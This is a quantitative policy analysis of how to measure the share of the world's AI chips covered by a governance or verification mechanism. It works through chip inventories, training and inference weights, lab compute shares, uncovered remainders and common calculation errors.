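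Laptops are hard to count because most have only a small graphics processor built into the main chip. Peddie, in *Q3’25 PC GPU shipments increased by 2.5% from last quarter*, counts 76.6 million PC GPUs of all kinds in the third quarter of 2025, of which 12.0 million were desktop cards. He expects 25% of PCs to have a separate GPU over the next five years. Applying that share to the quarter's 65 million PC processors gives about 16 million separate GPUs, and subtracting the desktop cards leaves about 4 million in laptops. If each were as fast as an RTX 4060, a year's laptops would add about 1 million H100e. The true number may be higher, since Tom's Hardware's *Discrete graphics card sales hit four-year record despite soaring memory prices* attributes the market's strength to notebook graphics.

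Phones show why raw speed can't be the only test for what to include. Apple rates the AI processor in its recent iPhones at 35 trillion operations a second, or about 0.02 H100e. People buy roughly 1.2 billion phones a year. If all were that fast, they would add about 21 million H100e, more than all the AI chips sold in 2025. Most phones are slower, but even at a quarter of that speed they would add as much as the middle estimate for gaming cards. But a phone can run only very small models, and nobody has shown how to combine millions of phones for serious AI work.

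### When to include them

The denominator should include a consumer device if it can do the governed activity by itself, or in a group that someone could realistically assemble. In practice:

| Use being governed | What to do with consumer hardware |
|---|---|
| Training frontier models | Leave it out, and give the middle estimate on a separate line |
| Large commercial AI services | Leave out gaming cards, but include workstation cards in servers |
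| Private use of small open-weight or stolen models | Include every device with enough memory for the model, and count devices instead of speed |
| Secret stockpiles | Leave out scattered cards, but include any large group in one place or under one owner |

Counting devices makes sense for private use because one device may be enough to do harm, and a faster one doesn't make the harm much more likely. A mechanism that exists only on data-centre accelerators would then have very low coverage, even if every accelerator in the world had it.

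The verifier has to set a threshold for stockpiles. The draft agreement that would start monitoring at 16 H100s would start at 38 RTX 5090s or 128 RTX 5070s if measured by computing speed. A large internet café could have more than 128 RTX 5070s without running any AI, so inspectors would need a way to exempt such places, or a higher threshold for cards without fast links between them.

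## Separate totals for training and for inference

A company can use the same H100 to train a model one day and answer users' questions the next. A total for "training chips" or "inference chips" could therefore describe either *suitability*, meaning which chips could do the work, or *allocation*, meaning which chips are doing it now.

A suitability total for training includes every chip with a scale-up link, weighted by its 8-bit speed. The total for inference includes every chip that can run the model of interest at a useful speed, weighted by how much of that work it can do. Most accelerators belong in both totals, so adding the two would count those chips twice.

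An allocation total divides up each chip's time. If chip *i* spends a share *a* of its time on a particular use, the coverage figure for that use is:

$$C_{\text{use}} = \frac{\sum_{i \in K} a_i w_i}{\sum_{i \in D} a_i w_i}$$

Each chip's shares, including idle time, add up to 1, so an analyst can add allocation totals for different uses without double counting. A treaty verifier should normally rely on suitability, because a country could quickly switch its chips from serving users to training. Allocation is more useful for determining which of today's activities a rule reaches.

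### Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index

For inference, an analyst can take each chip's weight from the Inference Performance Index, which Li published at Epoch AI on 9 November 2026. It models how much agentic work a chip can do, given its computing speed, memory and links to other chips. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026), the index keeps the workload fixed and scores chips in GB300-equivalents. (GB300 here means one B300 chip in a 72-chip rack.) If *Q* is a chip's modelled output on that workload, its score is:

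$$\text{score} = \frac{Q_{\text{chip}}}{Q_{\text{GB300}}}$$

The workload has to be fixed because a system's output depends on how many requests it handles at once. Total output is the number of simultaneous requests times the speed of each, and each request slows as the number rises. Nexithon Technologies cites test results for Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack, the successor to the GB300 rack. With five requests at a time, the Vera Rubin rack generated 161 tokens a second for each and 804 in total. With 1,536 requests, it generated 32 tokens a second for each and 48,929 in total, about 61 times as many.

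The published comparisons give these weights:

| Chip and system | 8-bit speed (H100 = 1) | Agentic inference (H100 = 1) | GB300-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1 | 1 | 0.04 |
| B300 in an eight-chip server | 2.5 | 13 | 0.53 |
| B300 in a 72-chip rack (GB300) | 2.5 | 25 | 1 |

How can a chip with 2.5 times the computing speed and 2.4 times the memory bandwidth do 25 times as much work? A simplified calculation, which isn't Epoch AI's own model, shows how. Suppose *n* chips share a model whose weights take *W* gigabytes, and each agent has *k* gigabytes of working data. Every agent needs at least *s* tokens a second. A chip with memory *m* and bandwidth *b* can read *b*/*s* gigabytes in the time allowed for one token, and some of that goes on its share of the weights. The number of agents per chip is then at most:

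$$u = \frac{\min(b/s,\; m) - W/n}{k}$$

For a model with 480 GB of weights, 5 GB of working data per agent and a minimum of 50 tokens a second, this gives:

| System | Data each chip can read per token | Its share of the weights | Left for agents | Agents per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 H100s | 67 GB | 60 GB | 7 GB | 1.4 |
| 8 B300s | 160 GB | 60 GB | 100 GB | 20 |
| 72 B300s | 160 GB | 7 GB | 153 GB | 31 |

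The H100s use nearly all their bandwidth to reread the weights, so the B300s in a rack serve about 22 times as many agents per chip. The ratio also depends on the speed users demand. It falls to 14 at 25 tokens a second, and at 60 the eight H100s can't serve the model at all. This calculation ignores computing speed and the time chips spend waiting for one another, both of which Li's index accounts for.

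### How far to trust the index

Measurements support a gap this large. Artificial Analysis's AA-AgentPerf benchmark replays real coding-agent sessions to measure the most agents a system can run while meeting targets for speed and time to first token. Mujtaba's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports that a GB300 supported 57.5 agents and an H200 only 1.4, a ratio of 41. (The 20x in the headline is probably per megawatt, since a GB300 has about twice the rated power of an H200.) The H200 has more memory than the H100, so Li's ratio of 25 looks conservative compared with this result.

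The effect of the rack is less certain. Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* (2026) cites SemiAnalysis measurements of the B200 running DeepSeek's R1 model. Each chip produced 941 tokens a second in an eight-chip server and 4,130 in a 72-chip rack, 4.4 times as many. In Li's index, the B300 produces 1.9 times as many in a rack. The two figures are compatible because the chips and workloads differ, but an analyst should treat the rack's advantage as uncertain by a factor of two or more. An inventory also needs separate entries for chips in racks and chips in ordinary servers.

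Other workloads can change how chips rank as well as the performance gaps between them. *The xPU-athalon* (Golden, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared eight kinds of accelerator and found that the best one depended on model size, text length and the number of requests. Running Llama 3.1 70B took anywhere from 2 to 576 chips, depending on the type. Groq's chip was among the best at generating text only when the comparison ignored communication between chips. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) likewise argues that agents used for different jobs need quite different ratios of computing speed to memory. A single index based on agentic inference is therefore a good default for that workload, but a poor one for a regulator interested in small chatbots or image generators.

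Software can also change a chip's output without any change to the chip. Wing VC reports that AMD's MI355X went from 192 to 3,660 tokens a second on one model between February and May 2026, a 19-fold gain, after three changes to an open-source program. A mechanism limited to Nvidia chips would have covered a smaller share of inference that spring, even though the number of chips was the same. Storage can affect output too. Nexithon Technologies describes a test by the storage company WEKA and the cloud provider Nebius in which eight B300s produced 3.7 times as many tokens per hour when they could fetch earlier context from shared storage. Without shared storage, 60% of the work of reading prompts repeated work already done.

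It makes sense for a coverage series to fix both the software version and the workload, and to recalculate earlier years when either changes. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX InferenceXv3* could supply measured weights. It runs agentic coding traffic continuously on more than 1,000 chips, including the H200, several Blackwell systems and AMD's MI300X, and SemiAnalysis has published the whole dataset.

An index also removes the need to estimate how many agents the world's chips could run. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that chips made in the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's best models, or billions on cheaper ones. Using cheaper models in the estimate raises the total at least tenfold, but changes the covered share much less if agents per chip rise by about the same factor for covered and uncovered chips.

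### Inference capacity has grown faster than computing speed

Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* combines the index with Epoch AI's chip sales data to calculate that agentic inference capacity grew 4.6-fold. 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold over the same year, so the average unit of computing speed came with 77% more inference capacity than a year earlier.

The two growth rates give different coverage figures for the same mechanism. If both describe the total stock and no chips were retired, a mechanism on only the chips added that year would cover 62% of computing speed (1 − 1/2.6) but 78% of inference capacity (1 − 1/4.6). A register that listed every chip at the start of the year and was not updated would cover 38% of computing speed and 22% of inference capacity by the end. Advocates of a mandate on new chips and critics of an ageing register therefore both have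 a reason to quote the inference figure.

An earlier estimate of supply was a little lower. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026) modelled how many tokens the world's chips could generate and estimated that this total was growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand for tokens was growing about tenfold, although the two are hard to compare directly. The next chips could widen the gap between the measures again. In Nvidia's own measurements, reported in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026), the Vera Rubin rack did up to 30 times as much agentic work per megawatt as the GB300 rack. The factor of 30 probably applies only at the most favourable operating point, so it would be too high as a general weight.

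### Who uses the compute now

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that OpenAI used about 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. It started from OpenAI's disclosure that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity, up from 0.6 a year earlier. Epoch AI converted this power into about 1.7 million H100e by estimating which Nvidia chips OpenAI was using. As a check, it divided OpenAI's reported $16 billion of cloud spending by plausible rental prices and got a broadly similar answer. If chips take one quarter to install, 16 million H100e were running worldwide and OpenAI's share was 11%. If they take two quarters, 12 million were running and its share was about 14.5%.

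Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) followed in September with figures for five labs. The evidence column below comes mainly from the May account, and the shares are based on an assumed 16 million H100e in operation.

| Lab | Compute used, December 2025 (H100e) | 90% interval | Share of world | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% | Its disclosed power capacity |
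| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% | Google's chips, less those for cloud customers and other products |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% | An OpenAI memo on its power capacity, and known sites |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% | Meta's chips, less those that choose posts and adverts |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% | Its two data centres in Memphis |

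The five add up to 6.1 million H100e, or 38%. With the longer installation delay, the share would be 51%, but the Google and Meta estimates would probably shrink too, because they are based partly on chips those companies had bought. Epoch AI's conclusion that the five probably used less than half of the world's compute is therefore reasonable but not certain. Its count also leaves out the chips that cloud companies use to sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, which could add as much as 5% of the world total.

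Much of the rest probably runs recommendation systems, smaller developers' models, open-weight models and software for images or biology. An agreement with the five labs could therefore cover nearly all frontier training but only about 38% of AI compute. That share is likely to rise even if no one else signs. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, and each dollar buys more computing speed every year.

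### What the labs use it for

There is much less evidence on how labs divide their compute. Epoch AI estimates from reported figures that OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute to serve users and half for research and development (R&D), which includes training. In 2024, a larger share went to R&D. Most of that year's R&D compute went to research and experiments rather than the *final training runs* that produced released models, and Epoch AI sees the same pattern at other labs. It gives no uncertainty range for either split.

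If the 2024 pattern continued, final training runs took less than half of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2025, and so less than a quarter of the company's total. That is under 440,000 H100e, or less than 3% of the world's working compute.

The largest known training run took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, by Epoch AI's count. If all 16 million H100e ran for a year at 20% of their 8-bit peak, which is about what Meta achieved with Llama 3.1, they would perform 2 × 10²⁹ operations, 400 times as many. A denominator made up only of chips doing final training runs would therefore be tiny, and it could change a lot in the week that one run ended.

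Outsiders can't easily see how compute is split between training and inference. Power use is one clue, since Golden and colleagues found that Nvidia's GPUs drew only about 45–60% of their rated power when limited by memory, as they usually are when generating text. But AMD's MI300 and two less common designs drew 75–100%, so an inspector would have to know which chips a site used before inferring anything from its electricity use. Experiments and final runs would be even harder to tell apart, because both are training.

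### The case for counting only training

Laws that single out advanced models usually do so by training compute. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, set its line for frontier models at 10²⁶. A regulator applying such a law needs to know which chips could cross the line. If a run takes *F* operations and lasts *t* seconds on chips that each achieve *R* operations a second, the number of chips is:

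$$n = \frac{F}{Rt}$$

An H100 running at 40% of its 16-bit peak performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Crossing the EU's training compute threshold in 90 days would take about 3,250 of these chips, and crossing California's would take about 32,500. Few owners have that many, so a total for training compute can focus on a manageable number of sites. Controls on training can also prevent a dangerous model from being created, whereas controls on inference have to cover every copy of it.

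However, owners can change what their chips do. SpaceX's AI unit agreed in 2026 to rent its whole Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100e, to Anthropic. Epoch AI's May account doesn't break down what Anthropic runs there, and a verifier who had classified the site by its former user's work would have had to reclassify it. The type of chip doesn't determine its use either. Peake notes in *AI Chip Architectures* that Google trains its Gemini models on TPUs and will supply up to a million of them to Anthropic, which can use them to both train and serve its Claude models. Some newer designs are more specialised, such as the Cerebras chips that OpenAI uses for inference, but they are still a small part of the world total.

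Training compute alone is also becoming a weaker guide to what AI systems can do. Agents generate a lot of text to produce their results, and Koparkar cites data from the model marketplace OpenRouter showing that agentic work uses 15 times as many tokens as a simple chat request. Someone with a trained model and ten times as many inference chips can run ten times as many agents, or let each one try a task more often, without further training. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best scores on Epoch's capabilities index rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which generate long chains of text before answering, and with more reinforcement learning. This timing doesn't prove that inference caused the improvement, but it's a good reason to count inference too.

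### Reinforcement learning belongs partly to both

The law may treat all reinforcement learning as training, and SB 53 explicitly counts it towards its threshold. But part of reinforcement learning is generating attempts at a task, which puts the same demands on a chip as serving users. INTELLECT-2 used four times as much computing to generate attempts as to update the model, so about 80% of the run's computing served training but had the hardware needs of inference.

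An analyst can give a chip a mixed weight for such work. If an H100 would spend a share *g* of its time generating text, and another chip is *r* times as fast at that and *v* times as fast at updating the model, then the other chip is worth:

$$w = \frac{1}{\dfrac{g}{r} + \dfrac{1-g}{v}}$$

With *g* at 0.8, *r* at 25 and *v* at 2.5, a GB300 counts as about 9 H100s, compared with 2.5 for ordinary training and 25 for agentic inference. The calculation assumes that the attempts resemble Li's agentic workload and that INTELLECT-2's ratio applies to time on H100s. Frontier labs may use quite different ratios.

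The same overlap affects estimates of allocation. Suppose a lab divides its compute evenly between R&D and serving users, half of the R&D compute goes to reinforcement learning, and 80% of that goes to generating attempts. Then 70% of the lab's compute generates text, although only 50% serves users. Researchers who use coding agents also run inference for R&D, and Epoch AI found in October that OpenAI researchers' spending on these agents was doubling roughly every month. Anyone publishing separate totals should therefore say whether they classify compute by its purpose or by the operation the chips perform.

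### A mechanism that covers training chips but few inference chips

A hypothetical country requires a licence for any site with more than 1,000 accelerators, and inspectors check what licensed sites train. It has 800,000 H100s in large clusters, all licensed. It also has 80,000 GB300s at about 100 exempt sites, each with 11 racks of 72 chips. Its coverage is:

| Measure | Weight of a GB300 (H100 = 1) | Coverage figure |
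|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1 | 91% |
| Ordinary training | 2.5 | 80% |
| Reinforcement learning, at INTELLECT-2's ratio | 9 | 53% |
| Agentic inference | 25 | 29% |

The licence would seriously constrain a company that owned a single exempt site and wanted to train a frontier model from scratch. The site's 792 chips amount to about 2,000 H100e. At the speeds used above, they would take four years to reach 10²⁶ operations and 20 years to match the largest known run. But they could pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ in about five months, so the licence wouldn't stop the company from training smaller models that the EU's law still covers.

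It would constrain an owner of many exempt sites much less. Someone who controlled all 100 could train one model across them, synchronising over the internet. Even if that took 2.5 times as many operations, as the earlier formula for DiLoCo suggests, the sites could do the equivalent of a 10²⁶-operation run in about five weeks. A limit on each owner's total would close this gap better than a lower limit on each site.

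The licence would barely restrict deployment. If each GB300 could run 57.5 agents, as in the AA-AgentPerf result, one exempt site could run about 45,000 agents at once, and all the exempt sites together could run 4.6 million. The 800,000 licensed H100s could run about 1.1 million, assuming each runs as many as an H200. A company that had stolen a finished model, or downloaded an open one, could therefore run it at a very large scale without being inspected.

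Reinforcement learning would let a licensed developer avoid much of the oversight too. The developer could generate attempts at the exempt sites and send them to a licensed cluster, which would only update the model. At INTELLECT-2's ratio, inspectors who counted operations at the licensed cluster would record 2 × 10²⁵ for a run that took 10²⁶. To count the rest, they would need records of where the attempts came from, or the licence would have to cover the sites that generated them.

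## One chip inventory worked through under each measure

If a security feature existed in every Nvidia Blackwell chip and in no others, by late October 2025 it would have covered about 12% of the AI chips on record and 35% of their combined computing speed. These and the other coverage figures, totals and memory figures in this section are calculated from a table of chip sales that Epoch AI compiled in January 2026, and Epoch AI hasn't published them. The table has a row for each chip model and quarter, with low and high estimates for most rows. Epoch AI has since extended and revised its database, so the results below describe late 2025, not today.

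### The inventory

The table gives the number of chips and their H100e but not their memory, which has to come from datasheets. It also combines the H100 and H200 in one row, so their sales have to be split. Applying the quarterly shares Epoch AI estimated for its bandwidth total, and counting all sales in that row after March 2025 as H200s, gives 1.26 million H200s and 3.04 million H100s. This is close to Epoch AI's other estimate that about 1.3 million H200s had shipped by the start of 2026, although that estimate relies on the doubtful total of 2 million mentioned earlier.

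Sources also differ on how much memory the B200 has. SemiAnalysis lists 180 GB, while DigiTimes describes the 288 GB B300 as having 50% more memory than its predecessor, which implies 192 GB. The inventory uses 180 GB. Using 192 GB would raise Blackwell's share of world HBM by less than one percentage point.

| Chip | Memory per chip (GB) | Chips (millions) | H100e (millions) | HBM (million GB) | Share of chips | Share of H100e | Share of HBM |
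|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100, A800 | 80 | 1.02 | 0.32 | 81 | 4.9% | 1.8% | 4.2% |
| Nvidia H100, H800 | 80 | 3.16 | 3.16 | 253 | 15.3% | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| Nvidia H200 | 141 | 1.26 | 1.26 | 178 | 6.1% | 7.0% | 9.1% |
| Nvidia H20 | 96 | 1.50 | 0.22 | 144 | 7.2% | 1.2% | 7.3% |
| Nvidia B200 | 180 | 1.60 | 4.05 | 288 | 7.7% | 22.4% | 14.7% |
| Nvidia B300 | 288 | 0.94 | 2.37 | 270 | 4.5% | 13.1% | 13.8% |
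| Google TPU v4, v4i | 32, 8 | 0.29 | 0.04 | 9 | 1.4% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Google TPU v5e | 16 | 2.36 | 0.47 | 38 | 11.4% | 2.6% | 1.9% |
| Google TPU v5p | 95 | 0.66 | 0.31 | 63 | 3.2% | 1.7% | 3.2% |
| Google TPU v6e | 32 | 2.26 | 2.10 | 72 | 10.9% | 11.6% | 3.7% |
| Google TPU v7 | 192 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 15 | 0.4% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Amazon Trainium1, Inferentia | 32 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 32 | 4.8% | 1.1% | 1.6% |
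| Amazon Trainium2 | 96 | 2.50 | 1.69 | 240 | 12.1% | 9.3% | 12.3% |
| AMD MI250X to MI355X | 128–288 | 0.79 | 1.02 | 152 | 3.8% | 5.6% | 7.8% |
| Huawei 910B | 64 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 38 | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| Huawei 910C | 128 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 83 | 3.1% | 2.8% | 4.3% |
| Total | | 20.68 | 18.08 | 1,957 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

(The H800 and A800 are versions of the H100 and A100 that Nvidia made for China.)

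Nvidia accounts for 46% of the chips and 63% of the H100e in this inventory. Both shares are a little lower than in Epoch AI's newer overview, mostly because the January table predates the cut to the Trainium2 estimate. With that cut, they rise to 48% and 66%. The main calculations below use the January rows so that anyone can reproduce them from a single table, and the effect of the cut is covered with the other uncertainties.

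### Three mechanisms

Each of these hypothetical mechanisms covers chips at the "capable" level:

- *Blackwell only*: a feature that Nvidia introduced with Blackwell and can't add to older chips.
- *Hopper and Blackwell*: a feature that works on both generations, including the H20 and H800.
- *Everything except Huawei*: an agreement that includes all the other designers in the table.

The calculation for Blackwell goes as follows:

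1. Add up B200 sales by quarter, from late 2024 to October 2025: 201,198 + 520,940 + 436,018 + 347,023 + 96,588 = 1,601,767.
2. Do the same for the B300, which went on sale in mid-2025: 215,467 + 541,067 + 180,066 = 936,600.
3. Add the two to get 2,538,367 covered chips. Dividing by all 20,676,431 chips gives 12.3%.
4. Add up the H100e for the same rows, which comes to 6,413,260, or about 2.53 per chip. Dividing by 18,083,714 gives 35.5%.
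5. Multiply each model by its memory: 1,601,767 × 180 GB plus 936,600 × 288 GB is 558 million GB. Dividing by 1,957 million gives 28.5%.
6. Subtract to find the uncovered remainder: 18.1 million chips, with 11.7 million H100e and 1.4 billion GB of HBM.

The same steps give the rest of this table:

| Measure and denominator | Blackwell only | Hopper and Blackwell | Everything except Huawei |
|---|---|---|---|
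| Number of chips | 12% | 41% | 94% |
| H100e | 35% | 61% | 96% |
| HBM capacity | 29% | 58% | 94% |
| H100e, chips with any scale-up link | 35% | 61% | 96% |
| H100e, chips with a link of at least 400 GB/s | 39% | 67% | 100% |
| Optional: H100e, with gaming cards added | 25% | 43% | 67% |

The Blackwell figure is nearly three times as high by computing power as by chip count. The average Blackwell chip is 3.9 times as fast as the average uncovered chip but has only 2.9 times as much memory, so the HBM figure falls between the other two. The gap is smaller for Hopper and Blackwell together because Hopper includes 1.5 million slow H20s.

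The any-link filter makes no visible difference, since it removes at most some of Amazon's oldest chips. The stricter filter removes every Huawei chip, along with the A100s, the H800s and the older TPUs. This takes all the chips the third mechanism misses out of the denominator, so its coverage rises to 100%, and a negotiator who saw only that row might conclude that Huawei didn't matter.

The gaming row uses the earlier rough estimate of 150 million cards in use, totaling 7.7 million H100e. Including those cards in a plain count would reduce Blackwell's coverage to 1.5%.

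The table has no row for agentic inference because the published comparisons from Li's index leave out most of these chips. As an upper estimate, the Blackwell-only mechanism covers 74–84% if every Blackwell chip counts as 13 to 25 H100s, as the B300 does in that index, and every other chip keeps its H100e value. The true figure is probably lower, since chips such as the H200 and MI300X would score higher on agentic work than their computing speed implies.

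When coverage is already high, differences are easier to see in the uncovered share. Huawei's chips are 6.0% of the total by number, 3.9% by computing speed and 6.2% by memory. An increase in coverage from 94% to 96% shrinks the uncovered share by a third. The memory figure is the better one for a verifier worried about China running models rather than training them, and it is more than 50% larger than the speed figure.

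### The size of the gap left by Google's TPUs

A mechanism that covers every chip except Google's TPUs misses 27% of chips, 17% of H100e and 10% of HBM. These shares differ because the average TPU in the inventory has about 0.55 H100e and 35 GB of HBM, while the average chip from the other makers has 1.0 H100e and 117 GB.

The TPU v5e has little compute and memory, so it makes up 11.4% of chips but only 2.6% of H100e and 1.9% of HBM. The v6e is almost as fast as an H100 but has only 32 GB of memory, so its share of H100e is slightly larger than its share of chips, and its share of HBM is much smaller. An official could choose memory as the measure to play down the missing TPUs, or a chip count to help bring Google into the agreement.

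The 17% figure is also less certain than the 27% figure. Under the assumptions Epoch AI used before it revised the mix of TPU models in January 2026, TPUs would have made up about 13% of H100e and 26% of chips. Better evidence about which models Google bought could therefore change the H100e share considerably while barely changing the share of chips.

If the TPUs are missing from the inventory instead of the mechanism, the error goes in the opposite direction. Removing them from the denominator raises the Blackwell-only figure from 35% to 43% of H100e, even though the feature covers the same chips.

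### Carrying the uncertainty through

Covered chips appear in both the numerator and the denominator, so an error in counting them partly cancels. Let *K* be the covered quantity and *U* the uncovered quantity, and let κ and υ be the proportional errors in each. For small errors, the proportional change in the coverage figure is:

$$\frac{\Delta C}{C} \approx (1 - C)(\kappa - \upsilon)$$

If every count is 10% too low, κ and υ are equal and the coverage figure doesn't change. If only the Blackwell count is 10% too low, correcting it raises Blackwell's share of H100e from 35.5% to 37.7%. Correcting only the numerator would give 39.0%, which overstates the increase by more than half.

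Errors in Nvidia's prices fall between these cases. Suppose Epoch AI's price estimates are too high for all Nvidia chips, and the true counts are 10% higher. The figure then rises by 1.2 points under the Blackwell-only mechanism and by 2.1 points when Hopper is covered too. The first rise is smaller because the count of uncovered Hopper chips also goes up, which offsets much of the effect of the higher Blackwell count.

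The next table adds up the 5th percentiles from Epoch AI's table, then the 95th percentiles. The last column combines low counts for covered chips with high counts for uncovered ones, and the reverse. Amazon's chips stay at their central values because Epoch AI's table gives no range for them.

| Mechanism | Measure | Central | Every count low | Every count high | Errors in opposite directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
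| Blackwell only | Chips | 12% | 13% | 12% | 9–17% |
| Blackwell only | H100e | 35% | 36% | 35% | 28–44% |
| Hopper and Blackwell | Chips | 41% | 42% | 40% | 32–51% |
| Hopper and Blackwell | H100e | 61% | 63% | 60% | 52–70% |
| Everything except Huawei | Chips | 94% | 94% | 94% | 91–96% |
| Everything except Huawei | H100e | 96% | 96% | 96% | 94–97% |

The world total is 21.7 million H100e in the "every count high" column, 45% more than the 15.0 million in the "every count low" column, but the coverage figures in those columns differ by less than three percentage points. The total amount of AI compute is therefore much less certain than the share that a mechanism covers. The absolute amount left uncovered is also uncertain, because errors in the counts don't cancel out as they do in the share. Under the Blackwell-only mechanism, it could be anywhere from 9.5 to 14.2 million H100e.

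The last column overstates the uncertainty because it assumes that every quarter's estimate for a group of chips is wrong in the same direction, and that the two groups are wrong in opposite directions. If the errors for Blackwell, Hopper, the A100 family and each of the other makers are independent of one another, the formula puts Blackwell's share at about 31–40% of H100e and 10–14% of chips.

For the first two mechanisms, the choice of measure matters more than the uncertainty in the counts. Even the pessimistic ranges measured in chips and in H100e don't overlap, though they come close for Hopper and Blackwell. For the agreement without Huawei, the uncertainty in the counts matters more. Switching measures changes its coverage by two percentage points, but not knowing exactly how many chips Huawei made could change it by more.

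These ranges leave out some errors, and two of the known ones lower Blackwell's share:

- Epoch AI's cut to Trainium2 removes 1.1 million uncovered chips, which raises Blackwell from 35% to 37% of H100e.
- Replacing the table's Blackwell and Hopper counts with Nvidia's own raises Blackwell from 35% to 40%.

With both corrections, Blackwell makes up 15% of chips and about 42% of H100e. The 42% is above the 31–40% range, so that range was too narrow, though the figure would be slightly lower if many of the extra Blackwell chips were the slower B100. The corrected figures are the best estimate for October 2025. The Nvidia correction has much less effect on the Hopper and Blackwell mechanism, raising its share from 61% to 63%, because the error was in how sales were divided between the two generations and the mechanism covers both.

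The assumed number of H200s is a minor source of error by comparison. Blackwell's share of HBM would rise from 28.5% to 29.7% if every H200 were really an H100, and would fall to 27.9% if there were 2 million H200s.

### The same remainder in one place or thousands

At 90% coverage, about 1.81 million H100e in this inventory are uncovered. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about that much at the end of 2025. The table compares one site that holds all the uncovered compute with 5,000 owners who hold equal shares of it. It assumes H100s that achieve 20% of their 8-bit peak in training, and uses the measured 1.4 agents per H200 as a rough guide to inference.

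| | One site | Each of 5,000 owners |
|---|---|---|
| Computing speed | 1.81 million H100e | 362 H100e |
| Electricity for the whole facility | 2.5 gigawatts | 0.5 megawatts |
| Time to pass the EU's training threshold (10²⁵ operations) | 4 hours | 2.2 years |
| Time to match the largest known training run (5 × 10²⁶) | 8 days | 110 years |
| Agents running at once | 2.5 million | 500 |

For frontier training, the single site is far more dangerous. It would be about 1.6 times as large as SpaceX's Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre today. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that trend continues, someone will have a site this large within about five months.

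The single site is also much easier to find and inspect. Its cooling equipment would be visible from space, and inspectors would need access to only one place. Half a megawatt of computers can fit inside an ordinary building, so checking the 5,000 owners would take thousands of visits. Scattering the chips would do little to help control deployment, because the owners could together run the same 2.5 million agents.

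If the 5,000 owners trained a frontier model together over the internet, they would need about 5.3 times as many operations as a single site, by the earlier formula for DiLoCo, and would take about six weeks to match the largest known run. This is a rough extrapolation from experiments with far fewer participants. It also assumes that all the owners would take part and keep their chips on the run, and getting them to do so is probably the greater obstacle. Chips that belong to thousands of unrelated companies are therefore much less of a training risk than chips that one organisation has hidden in thousands of buildings, so the number of owners is a better guide to this risk than the number of sites.

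In practice, the compute left outside an agreement usually belongs to a mix of large and small owners. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. An agreement with those five would leave out 29%, or about 5.8 million of the 20 million H100e sold by then. SpaceX's two Memphis data centres would make up about a tenth of that remainder, and the other owners would include Chinese companies, smaller clouds and universities. Adding SpaceX to the agreement would raise coverage by only three percentage points but bring in one of the largest owners still outside it.

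Huawei's chips are also partly concentrated. The Horinger campus has about 81,000 H100e, equal to 11% of the 710,000 that the third mechanism does not cover. Smuggled chips are probably more scattered, but nobody outside the smuggling networks knows how many ended up with the same buyer.

An analyst can capture most of this by reporting the remainder together with the largest single owner's holding and the number of owners above a chosen size. None of the 5,000 equal owners would have close to the roughly 3,250 H100s needed to pass the EU's threshold in 90 days.

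### Common errors and their signs

Each error in this table is a mistake someone could easily make with the Blackwell-only figure:

| Error | Calculation | Wrong result | Correct result | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100e divided by chips | 6.41 / 20.68 | 31% | 35% of H100e | Too low |
| Chips divided by H100e | 2.54 / 18.08 | 14% | 12% of chips | Too high |
| Covered stock divided by one year's sales | 6.41 / 13.3 | 48% | 35% of H100e | Too high |
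| Share of one quarter's sales reported as a share of the stock | 2.24 / 3.89 | 58% | 35% of H100e | Too high |
| Blackwell dies counted as chips | 5.08 / 23.21 | 22% | 12% of chips | Too high |
| Each die given a whole chip's speed | 12.83 / 24.50 | 52% | 35% of H100e | Too high |
| Covered chips counted to an earlier date than the total | 6.41 / 20 | 32% | about 43% of H100e | Too low |

**Mixed units** are hard to notice in this inventory because the totals are so similar, at 20.7 million chips and 18.1 million H100e. Dividing covered H100e by the total number of chips multiplies the correct share by the average speed of a chip in H100e. That average is 0.87 in this table, so the result is too low. When enough newer chips replace or outnumber the old ones, the average will pass 1 and the same mistake will make coverage look too high.

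**Mixing stock and sales** usually makes a new mechanism's coverage look too high. Blackwell chips made up 58% of the H100e sold in the third quarter of 2025 but only 35% of all H100e sold by October. Both are valid coverage figures if the analyst labels them correctly. Dividing that quarter's Blackwell sales by the whole stock gives 12%, which understates coverage.

**Counting dies** changes the count for Blackwell but not for Hopper. This is worse than doubling every count, which would leave shares unchanged. Using sparse rates for Blackwell and dense rates for everything else affects H100e in the same way as giving each die a whole chip's speed, and both errors produce 52%.

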